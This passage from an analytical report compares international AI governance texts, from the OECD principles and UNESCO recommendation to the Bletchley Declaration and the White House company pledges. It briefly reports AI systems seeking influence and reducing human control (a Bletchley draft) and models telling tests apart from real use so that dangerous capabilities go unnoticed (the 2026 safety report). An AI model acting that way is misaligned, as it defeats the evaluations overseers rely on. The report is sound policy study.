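According to an OECD presentation, the six non-members of the OECD that adhered in May 2019 were Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since become members. By December 2023 the number of adherents was 46: 38 members and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine.

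The OECD AI Principles now have either 47 or 48 adherents. The OECD's AI website lists 47. But when Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counted it among ten non-member adherents. Together with the OECD's 38 members, that makes 48 countries. The website may be out of date, or it may count the European Union differently.

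Either way, about a quarter of the UN's members have adhered. The United States has adhered from the start. China, India and Russia were not on the December 2023 list, and Egypt was the only African country on it. China has not adhered since, so the recommendation fails the reach test on the narrower reading. It does little better on the wider one, although the OECD invites all other countries to join.

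The Global Partnership on AI, which exists partly to put the principles into practice, reaches a few more countries. It merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024 and had 46 member countries by February 2026, according to the OECD, including India, Senegal and Serbia, but not China.

Follow-up is better organised than for most soft law on AI. Twice a year the OECD invites a contact point in each participating country to report new AI policies through a standard survey, including details such as budgets and target groups. The answers go into a public database, which held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in January 2024. The 46 adherents and the EU had reported 850 of them. The OECD also published progress reports in 2021 and 2023, before the five-year review in 2024.

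Governments fill in the survey themselves, though, and research grants and safety laws both count as initiatives. About 290 of the adherents' entries concerned research and development. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee, not individual governments, must report to the OECD Council. Its next report is due in 2029, and later ones at least once every ten years, although the best AI models are often obsolete within a year. Several adherents asked for stronger monitoring, with benchmarks and case studies.

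It is hard to know what the OECD principles changed. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, and 41 adherents had one by early 2024, but many would probably have written one anyway as AI became more important. The principles' effect on the wording of later laws and principles is easier to trace, and is the sort of influence that supporters of soft law expect. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both took up the OECD's updated definition of an AI system, and the United Kingdom and Israel wrote national principles that reflect the OECD's.

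### The G20 principles

The G20, then a forum of 19 large economies and the EU, took up the OECD principles within three weeks. Its trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, with every member represented. In a joint statement, they committed to "a human-centered approach to AI", guided by principles drawn from the OECD text (G20, 2019). The leaders welcomed the principles in their declaration at the Osaka summit later that month (republished in G20, 2024). Both documents describe the principles as non-binding.

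Thirteen of the 19 countries had already adhered to the OECD recommendation. The other six were China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Through the G20, the United States and China endorsed the same AI principles more than four years before Bletchley, and the G20 principles easily pass the reach test on the narrower reading. China and Russia even accepted the sentence that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values".

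They could accept it partly because the G20 version required less. Its annex reproduces the OECD's five principles and five recommendations almost word for word. The principles mostly describe what developers and other AI actors should do, and the recommendations are for governments. The G20 (2019) "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without approving them.

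The G20 also left out most of the OECD document's text other than the principles. Its annex contains no definitions, so two governments could disagree about what counts as an AI system. Countries cannot adhere to the annex, and no committee has to report on how members apply it. The OECD's review covers the G20 members that have adhered to the OECD text, but China has not adhered to it.

Besides making a general commitment to a human-centred approach, the ministers promised to keep striving for international cooperation and to "endeavor to work together" on research, policy and the exchange of information. This barely passes the promise test, because the members themselves would be cooperating.

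The G20 principles do not meet the subject criterion because they do not specifically address severe risks from AI. The ministers listed the challenges they saw in AI as changes in the labour market, privacy, security, ethical issues, new digital divides and the need to build skills. Only "security" could include the severe risks, and the statement's separate section on security is about vulnerabilities in the digital economy that deter consumers and businesses. The closest wording in the annex is the OECD's original phrase about "unreasonable safety risk". The annex lacks the clause on overriding AI systems that the OECD added in 2024, because that revision did not change the G20's separate text.

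### UNESCO's recommendation on ethics

UNESCO took longer and included far more countries. Its General Conference ordered a draft recommendation in November 2019 and adopted the final text on 23 November 2021. UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation* describes it as the first global standard on AI ethics, adopted by all 193 member states.

UNESCO's 193 members in 2021 differed from the UN's 193 in that they included Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue, but not Israel, Liechtenstein or the United States. The first Trump administration had withdrawn the United States at the end of 2018, so China took part in adopting the text but the country with the most frontier developers did not. The recommendation therefore passes the reach test on the wider reading but lacks the United States on the narrower one, which is the reverse of the OECD recommendation's result.

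The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023. American officials said one reason was concern about China filling the gap left by the US, including in setting standards for AI. Two years later, the second Trump administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of December 2026. It objected to UNESCO's social and cultural agenda and its admission of Palestine, and AI ethics played little part in its objections.

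UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is much longer than the OECD text. It sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including data, gender, culture, education, health and the environment. It gives no single definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would have to change with the technology. Instead, it describes the features of AI that matter ethically, such as the capacity to process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour.

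Some rules in UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence are stricter and clearer than anything in the OECD principles. Under the Recommendation, governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It also calls for a human to make the final decision where the outcome may be irreversible or a matter of life and death. Its principle on human oversight states that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability".

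That last principle is about who is responsible for a decision. The drafters assumed that people choose when to hand control to an AI system and can take it back, which may not be true in a loss-of-control scenario. An official who approves a computer's decision on a benefits claim without checking it would violate the principle, but the principle offers no guidance on a system that its operators are trying and failing to stop.

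The principle on safety and security takes up one short paragraph. Under it, all those involved should avoid, prevent and eliminate "unwanted harms (safety risks)" and "vulnerabilities to attack (security risks)". It proposes doing this through better access to good-quality data for training and validating models, with privacy protected. Good data may well make a medical diagnosis system safer, but a frontier model can be dangerous because it has learned too much, for instance about chemistry. The paragraph does not mention testing for dangerous abilities.

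A broader clause, headed "Proportionality and Do No Harm", calls for procedures to assess risk and measures to prevent harm where harm to people or to "society at large" is possible. A government could apply this clause to a frontier model more plausibly than any other passage. But it covers "any harm", from a rejected loan application to a pandemic, without distinguishing by severity. The long-term concern in the text is that AI could challenge "humans' special sense of experience and agency", which is about how people see themselves rather than whether they survive.

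The recommendation therefore fails the test on subject and only weakly passes the one on promise. Member states are to apply it "on a voluntary basis" by taking appropriate steps, including legislation if necessary. They adopted this extensive advice for themselves, so it does describe their own conduct, but each government is free to choose which parts to follow. Some of the states that approved the sentence against mass surveillance carry out mass surveillance themselves.

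UNESCO developed a readiness assessment to help countries apply the text. Governments that volunteer work with UNESCO and local experts to complete a long questionnaire about their country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. The questions include whether the country has a data protection law, how many people are online and whether universities teach AI ethics. Each assessment produces a national report with recommendations, and dozens of countries have taken part.

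This is more follow-up than the G20 provides, and it may help a country writing its first AI policy. But it measures institutions without examining any model, so a country could do very well on it while a company on its territory trained a dangerous model.

### The Security Council meeting of July 2023

By 2023, advances in AI had changed the discussion. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In May 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

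The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. The United Kingdom, which held the Council's presidency that month, chose the topic. Security Council Report (2023), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, saw the meeting as part of a wider British campaign to draw attention to rapid progress in AI. In June, the British government had announced its own AI summit.

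UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke first at the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). He told members that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and that without action on those risks, "we are derelict in our responsibilities to present and future generations". He also said that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause death and destruction on a horrific scale, and called AI's interaction with nuclear weapons and biotechnology deeply alarming.

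Guterres said AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already widely available to the public and, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, could be moved around the world almost without trace. Another reason he gave was that private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

He welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, modelled on organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. He did not choose between these models, although an inspectorate needs legal access to facilities and a scientific panel needs only experts. His more specific requests were for a treaty by 2026 against lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and for agreement that humans should always control nuclear weapons.

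Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more concrete about frontier models and identified two dangers. The first was misuse, since a system that helps people understand biology may also help them make biological weapons. The second was unpredictability, because developers did not understand their own systems and problems could come to light after release. He compared this to building engines "without understanding the science of combustion".

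Clark's main proposal was testing. He told the Council that there were "no standards or even best practices for how to test frontier systems", which left governments dependent on what companies chose to disclose. He thought sensible regulation had to begin with the ability to measure what a system can do. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rules that might follow, and Clark warned that companies could capture the regulators without public investment in testing. His diagnosis was still sound, and state-led testing became one of the main subjects at Bletchley.

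The other invited expert, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, began with ways AI could serve peace, such as detecting disinformation and defending computer networks. He too later raised the risk of human extinction, and argued that humanity had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect people.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, came closest among the Council members to the language of frontier safety, calling for AI to remain controllable and for people to remain able to press a stop button at critical moments. The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, warned governments against using AI to censor or repress people. Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy questioned whether the Security Council was the right place to discuss AI and preferred to leave it to specialists in other forums.

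The meeting passes the subject test more clearly than any of the earlier texts, at least judging by what the main speakers discussed, but it fails the promise test because the Council adopted no resolution or presidential statement, a non-binding text that all 15 members must agree to. The United Kingdom had not planned for either. In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023), the British mission announced a "briefing", in which invited speakers inform the Council and members respond. Given Russia's doubts, an attempt to negotiate a text might well have failed, and Russia could have vetoed a resolution.

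The meeting showed that American, Chinese and British representatives were willing to discuss these risks together, three and a half months before their governments endorsed the same declaration. But an ambassador's speech states a government's position, which the government can drop at the next meeting without breaking a promise.

### The creation of the High-level Advisory Body

At the meeting, Guterres announced that he was convening an advisory board on AI as a first step towards the new UN body. The board would report on options for global governance by the end of the year. He launched it as the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened.

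The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI had 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Other members included the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The membership was broader than that of the G7 or the OECD, and it included both Chinese researchers and people who worked on frontier models in the United States.

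Governments made no commitments when UN Secretary-General António Guterres created the High-level Advisory Body on AI. He set it up on his own authority and picked its members, so no state had to vote for it or promise to follow its advice. The body had no power to inspect companies or request information from them. It covered more than frontier safety, including the benefits of AI and poorer countries' access to it as well as the risks. Its interim report appeared in December 2023, the month after the Bletchley summit.

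## What the Bletchley Declaration says and commits states to

The Bletchley Declaration is ten paragraphs long. The first three cover AI in general, including its uses in health and education and its risks to privacy, fairness and human rights, and could have appeared in the OECD or UNESCO texts. Frontier AI first appears in the fourth. From there, the governments define it, name the risks that worry them, assign responsibility to developers and set themselves an agenda.

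### The definition of frontier AI

The official text, published by the UK government, defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" with a broad range of uses, such as foundation models. It also includes some narrow AI, meaning systems built for one purpose, if they could have harmful capabilities. A program that designs proteins might qualify, for example. The models must match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models".

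The word "today's" could refer to November 2023 or to whatever day someone applies the definition. On the first reading, the threshold stays at roughly the level of GPT-4, which a great many ordinary models would meet by 2026. On the second, the threshold rises as models improve, so a model would drop out of the definition once better ones existed, although it would be no less dangerous than before. The second reading fits better with the governments' aim of maintaining their understanding as capabilities increase, but they named no body that could settle the question.

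### The risks, and how the wording changed

The Bletchley Declaration says that harm could arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. The governments are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI making disinformation worse. The declaration does not mention chemical or nuclear weapons, which appear in some later texts.

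The Bletchley Declaration states, in its best-known sentence, that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It gives no probability and doesn't define "catastrophic". The governments are concerned because nobody fully understands what frontier AI models can do, so their capabilities are hard to predict.

Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported for Bloomberg, in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, that British officials had circulated a draft dated 16 October. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The text changed in the two weeks between this draft and the final version.

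| Point | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Where it comes from | Models' "most dangerous capabilities" | Models' "most significant capabilities" |
| Control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
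| What developers are building | Capabilities that are "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | Systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

The final text keeps "catastrophic" but does not use "dangerous". The passage on control changed the most. The draft described a system that tries to gain power, while the final wording could describe an ordinary design fault. It isn't clear which governments wanted these changes. According to Milligan and Deutsch, the European Commission was pushing for a process of international cooperation on frontier safety and wanted any common approach to fit the EU's own AI legislation.

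### Beliefs, encouragement and promises

The verbs in the declaration separate what the governments believe from what they promise. The governments "affirm" something five times and "reaffirm" something once. These are statements of belief, as are the sentences in which they "recognise", "note" or "welcome" something. For example, affirming that it is urgent to understand a risk does not commit a government to studying it.

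The declaration's passage on developers belongs with its statements of belief. The governments affirm that those who build frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing and evaluations. They then "encourage" all relevant actors to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. This is the only sentence in which they encourage anyone to act, and the transparency need only be "context-appropriate". Companies did not have to agree to the passage, and the declaration sets no consequence for ignoring it.

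The promises are in the four places where the governments "resolve" to do something:

| What the governments resolve to do | Subject | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Work together, through existing forums, towards safe and responsible AI | AI in general | Any specific action |
| Intensify, sustain and widen cooperation to identify and understand the risks, and act on them "as appropriate" | Frontier AI | When action is appropriate, and what kind |
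| Support an inclusive international network of research on safety | Frontier AI | Money, members and a host |
| Keep up a global dialogue and continue safety research | AI in general, with research on frontier AI | A schedule and a budget |

The declaration therefore passes the subject and promise tests with the same sentences, unlike the OECD and UNESCO texts. But it only narrowly passes the promise test, because a government would more or less have to stop talking to the others about frontier AI to break the second promise.

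The agenda "will focus on" two things. The first is identifying risks of shared concern and building a common scientific understanding of them. The second is building "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country writes its own. These policies should include more transparency from private developers, ways to measure what models can do, tools for safety testing, and more expertise inside government. "Will focus on" expresses an intention about the governments' own conduct, but a looser one than "resolve".

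Almost any policy could satisfy the second part, because the governments recognise that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. The declaration uses the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" five times. It sets no risk threshold, common test or duty to report. The only date it gives is 2024, when the governments "look forward" to meeting again. On the three scales of legalisation, the declaration is low on obligation and precision, and it delegates nothing.

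People at the summit discussed stronger measures. The UK government's summary records a suggestion that governments might, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe. A model that reached a given level of capability would then have to pass a "gate" before release. Other suggestions were to test models early in training and to limit how often a system may fail. Participants also considered requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure, and argued over whether open-source models posed a special risk or helped safety research. They left all of this for later summits.

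### Who endorsed it

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union appear to have agreed to the declaration. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), describes them as agreeing to it and names several of them as "endorsing" it. The official page has no signatures and lists them under the words "The countries represented were", which on its own could mean only that they attended. A note under the declaration explains that "countries" includes international organisations acting within their powers, which is how the EU could take part.

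New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year later, and the British government added a line to the page. New Zealand had already signed the ministerial statement from the second summit, in Seoul, that May. In *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, Judith Collins, the minister responsible, called the declaration an important international agreement and emphasised productivity, innovation and economic growth. She did not mention frontier AI or catastrophic harm. Her emphasis is consistent with the declaration, much of which is about AI's benefits.

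### How China came to take part

News of China's invitation came on 19 September 2023 (Heren, 2023, *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*). The timing was awkward because it had emerged a week earlier that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, defended the invitation. HuffPost UK quoted him as saying that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology.

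Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Rishi Sunak asking him to cancel China's invitation to the summit. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control and that, given its attitude to international law, "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" there, The Independent reported. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), Sunak replied that no serious AI strategy was possible without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

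China accepted its invitation, but two days before the summit Chatham House still thought it might withdraw. The United States had just tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the next day President Xi Jinping had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported cooperation between countries and opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures".

At the opening session, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, called for a system of testing and assessment, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Reuters reported that he also said countries of every size had "equal rights to develop and use AI". Other delegates would almost certainly have connected that remark to the new chip controls.

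The Chinese delegation used the meeting to promote Xi's initiative and asked for developing countries to have more say in AI governance (Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*). It also wanted equal weight for development and security, and an international mechanism open to all countries. The declaration partly reflects these requests. In it, the governments refer to the digital divide and welcome policies that help developing countries build AI capacity, but they promise no money or chips for this.

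### The safety testing statement

On 2 November a smaller group of governments and companies discussed how to test new models. The UK government's record is titled "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", so it is the host's account of what participants agreed. The governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States took part, along with the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

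China took no part in that day's talks. When reporters asked why, Sunak said that inviting China to only part of the summit fit a policy of engaging where possible while guarding against risks, Reuters reported. He said he had wanted China to attend and sign up to the declaration, and that it had done both. The British government described the second day's group as countries "with shared values", Quartz reported.

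The statement is more specific than the declaration about who should do what:

- Developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests, and for reducing the risks they find.
- Governments recognise a growing role in making sure that outside evaluators test frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release.
- The tests should look for harmful capabilities, especially those that bear on national security, public safety and serious harm to society.
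- Governments plan to invest in their own ability to test models, and to share results with countries where a model will be available, if they can do so safely.
- Governments plan to exchange staff and skills, and to work towards shared test methods and eventually shared standards.

The verbs weaken this considerably. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest, and they "will plan to collaborate", so even the planning is in the future. The statement also does not cover what happens if a model fails a test. A company could let a government examine a model, receive an alarming result and still release the model without contradicting the document.

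The Declaration also contains no explicit promise by companies to hand over their models. That promise is in the chair's summary, where the UK recorded that participating companies would support independent evaluation of the next versions of their models. Companies also told the UK that its new institute could test models before release. Outsiders know of both undertakings only through the UK's account of the meeting.

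The declaration is easy to confuse with the statement on testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, said that 28 governments and the leading companies had jointly committed to test advanced models before release. The testing statement supports that only for the ten countries and the EU. China, India, Brazil and 15 other countries endorsed the declaration but had no part in the testing plan.

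The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought the testing agreement could have more substance than the declaration. It thought this would depend mainly on whether governments could get the work running quickly enough and obtain genuine cooperation from the companies.

### What the declaration promised and what the UK did

Much of what people remember from Bletchley comes from projects that the British government announced on its own, during the two-day summit and the week before, and is not in the declaration.

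| Outcome | Who undertook it | In the declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation on frontier risks | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Support for a network of safety research | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Another meeting in 2024 | 28 countries and the EU, as a hope | Yes, without a host |
| A report on the state of the science | The UK commissioned it, and the countries attending backed it | No |
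| Testing of new models before release | Ten countries, the EU and the companies | No |
| The AI Safety Institute | The UK | No |
| £80 million for AI projects in Africa | The UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others | No |

The UK also published a discussion paper on frontier risks on 25 October and a guide to safety practices for companies on 27 October. Seven developers published their safety policies the same day, and summit participants pressed other developers to do the same. None of these papers bound other governments, and the UK could have produced most of them without a summit.

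AI safety institutes fit the declaration's agenda, since governments agreed to develop public-sector expertise, but the declaration did not require any government to set one up. Sunak announced the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) the week before the summit. Its first milestone was to have a process ready in time to evaluate the next generation of models. By October 2024, it was the blueprint for a growing network of similar bodies in other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

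### The International AI Safety Report

The science report also began as a British proposal. Documents accompanying the October draft described a panel of academics from different countries who would summarise existing AI safety research every year but do no new studies. Each country at the summit would nominate its own experts. In the declaration itself, countries made only the broader promise to support a research network. They agreed separately, on 2 November, to back the report.

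The UK's science and technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, to chair the writing group. A panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise the group, so China could have a say in the report even though it was outside the testing agreement.

Bengio's group published an interim version of the report in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. That edition lost the support of the United States, the country with the most frontier developers, as the report's subject was becoming more urgent.

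In the 2026 edition, the experts reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish between a test and real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This finding bears directly on the Bletchley testing plan. The experts also noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

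The report is the most concrete result of the agenda's first part. It gives governments a common description of the risks, and ministers may find it harder to dismiss a danger when their own country's nominee has reviewed the evidence. But it makes no policy recommendations and doesn't examine whether the governments at Bletchley have kept their promises, so it provides little follow-up as the four tests define it.

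### The summits and contacts that followed

Sunak's government had wanted meetings every six months to check progress. The declaration contains no such schedule, but South Korea volunteered to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France volunteered to host the next full one a year after Bletchley. *After the Summit* (2023) gave the expected months as March and November 2024. Both summits took place later, but the Seoul meeting still fulfilled the hope of meeting again in 2024.

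*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke et al., 2025) reports that by January 2025 the United States and China had joined UN resolutions on AI, held one round of government talks and agreed to limit AI's role in the control of nuclear weapons. Unofficial dialogues between experts had also become more frequent. This is the kind of cooperation that governments resolved to pursue at Bletchley, but the declaration may have had little to do with it, since the two countries had their own reasons to discuss nuclear weapons.

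### Bletchley compared with the earlier texts

| Text or event | Reach | Subject | Promise | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | Fails: 42 states at first, with the United States but not China | Fails: AI in general | Passes: promote the principles and apply them in national policy | Regular policy surveys, a public database and reviews |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Passes on the wider reading: 193 members, with China but not the United States | Fails: AI in general | Passes weakly: voluntary steps | Reports by members and voluntary national assessments |
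| UN Security Council meeting, July 2023 | No endorsers, though the United States and China both spoke | Passes: speakers raised severe risks | Fails: no text | None |
| UN Advisory Body, October 2023 | No endorsers: 39 members serving as individuals | Fails: all of AI governance, frontier risks included | Fails: no promise by states | None of states' conduct |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Passes on the narrower reading: 28 states and the EU, with the United States and China | Passes: a definition and named risks | Passes weakly: cooperate and support research | None beyond the hope of another meeting |

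The Bletchley Declaration is the only agreement in the table that passes on reach, subject and promise, but it is among the weakest on follow-up. The OECD asks governments twice a year what they have done, whereas no one is required to collect information on the Bletchley countries' progress. The United States and China had already agreed to the G20 AI principles in 2019, so the new element at Bletchley was their agreement on frontier AI specifically.

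Speakers at the UN Security Council meeting went further than the declaration does, and some raised the possibility of human extinction. The Bletchley governments endorsed a shared text, but its wording is milder.

### Criticism of the declaration and the replies

The most common complaint is that the declaration is vague. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, said in comments published by the university that the summit would have failed if all that remained was "a toothless and vague declaration", some nice photos and good wishes. She said it would have succeeded if it led to an adequate and binding international agreement on AI ethics. Three years later, the summit has not led to one. The Council of Europe's treaty comes closest, but drafting began before the summit, and the treaty does not single out frontier AI.

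Defenders mostly accept that the text is thin, and argue that agreement on the problem had to come first. In *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, Meyer (2023) still called it a solid start. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) called it an important step because it showed an international consensus that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) stresses that it was remarkable for China, the EU and the United States to sign one declaration when they agreed on very little else.

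That defence is convincing for the declaration's subject. Before November 2023, diplomats who raised loss of control could expect some colleagues to treat it as science fiction. Afterwards, they could point to a text that both the United States and China had accepted. The defence is less convincing for the declaration's promises. The governments could have agreed on the same diagnosis and also promised to report each year on what they had done about it, which would have been a small burden.

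The summit's guest list is evidence of Sunak's diplomatic skill, but it has no bearing on how strong the declaration's text is. Some defenders nonetheless judge the summit by who attended. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, pointed to the presence of US vice president Kamala Harris, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the heads of leading AI companies.

Truss objected that China would not keep its word, but the declaration requires so little that this hardly matters. It gives no country access to another's models or secrets, so a government that cheated would gain almost nothing. The objection would be stronger against a promise to delay or limit a model. Such distrust may partly explain why the testing plan was limited to a smaller group, although leaving China out also meant the plan covered no Chinese models.

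Other critics objected to who was invited. Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade union bodies and human rights groups, signed an open letter to Sunak. They called the summit a "closed door event" that big technology companies dominated, and said it had marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most (Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). In the British government's defence, civil society groups did attend, and the government had held wider discussions beforehand, including at the Royal Society and with the trade body techUK. With about 150 places, it could not have invited everyone. But the companies also joined the second day's agreement on how to test their own products, which gave them influence that attending a preparatory workshop does not.

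The same letter complained that the organisers cared more about speculative risks than about harm AI was already doing. Amnesty International (2023) warned against "alarmist narratives" and said governments often used AI to cut costs in ways that made punitive policies harsher for marginalised people. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, welcomed China's inclusion but worried about the emphasis on frontier models over powerful systems that had been in use for a decade. City AM's *‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope* reported that civil society groups at the summit, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, issued a joint statement asking governments to prioritise regulating established harms.

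The declaration does mention these harms. In its third paragraph, the governments list fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight among the issues they must address, and call all of them "critically important". Many participants also said that work on frontier risks need not come at the expense of work on present ones. But the critics are right that the declaration's specific promises concern frontier AI, which gets its own agenda and research network. The only promise that covers bias or discrimination is the general one to work together through existing forums.

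Whether that is a fault depends on what else governments are doing. The OECD and UNESCO texts already covered discrimination and privacy, but no comparable text covered models that could help someone make a pathogen, so there was a case for a summit on the neglected subject. Critics answer that neither text is binding, and that people already harmed by unfair systems need enforceable law more than another set of principles.

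## Whether the Bletchley Declaration was the first

British ministers began calling the declaration a first before anyone had agreed to it. Six days before the summit, Sunak said he would push for the "first ever international statement about the nature of these risks", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). On 1 November the UK government announced a "world-first agreement" among leading AI nations. In the same press release, it said more carefully that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed for the first time on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI and on the need for international action. A day later, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak repeated his "first ever" claim and added that every nation at the summit had signed.

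Journalists often broadened the claim. ZDNET's *China and US part of multilateral pact to collaborate on AI risks* stayed fairly close to the government's version with "first such multilateral agreement", meaning an agreement to work together on frontier risks. Stacey and Milmo's *World powers sign joint declaration warning AI poses 'catastrophic' risk* (2023), in the Guardian, called it the first international declaration to deal with AI at all, as did Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Belga News Agency's *US, China and EU sign statement on risks of artificial intelligence* limited the claim to AI's "safe" development. The Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade called it the "first global statement on AI safety". The law firm Sidley was more cautious. Its *'World-First' Agreement on AI Reached* puts "world-first" in quotation marks and attributes the phrase to the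 British government.

The Bletchley Declaration does not claim to be the first agreement of its kind. In the official text, which the UK government published, the countries welcome "the international community's efforts so far" and refer repeatedly to existing international forums.

### The White House company pledges

In the summer of 2023 the most specific promises about frontier models came from companies. On 21 July President Joe Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the official announcement, lists eight pledges:

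- test AI systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as biological and cyber risks
- share information on managing risks with other companies, governments and researchers
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- develop watermarks or similar tools that show when AI made something
- report publicly what their systems can do, where they fall short and how people should use them
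- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other social risks
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies limited the scope and duration of their pledges. Pledges that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than any then released, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of released models, so those pledges exempted the best products on sale that summer. The companies also intended the pledges to lapse once regulations on substantially the same issues came into force (Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called the pledges a valuable first step that had to lead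 to binding rules (CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)).

Eight more companies made the same pledges in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Cohere is Canadian and Stability is British, so the group was no longer purely American.

The pledges pass the tests on subject and promise but fail the test on reach. A promise to test systems before release is more definite than anything governments resolved to do at Bletchley. Companies can make an international commitment, but these companies all made theirs to one government, and none of them was Chinese. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names 20 other governments that American officials consulted, and China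 is not among them. Eighteen of the 20 endorsed the Bletchley Declaration that November, but being consulted did not make them parties to the pledges.

At least one of the original seven companies, Inflection AI, also saw the pledges as American. When the G7 published its code of conduct in October, the company wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on the White House commitments and would make them operate "not just in the US but globally".

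### The G7 Hiroshima Process

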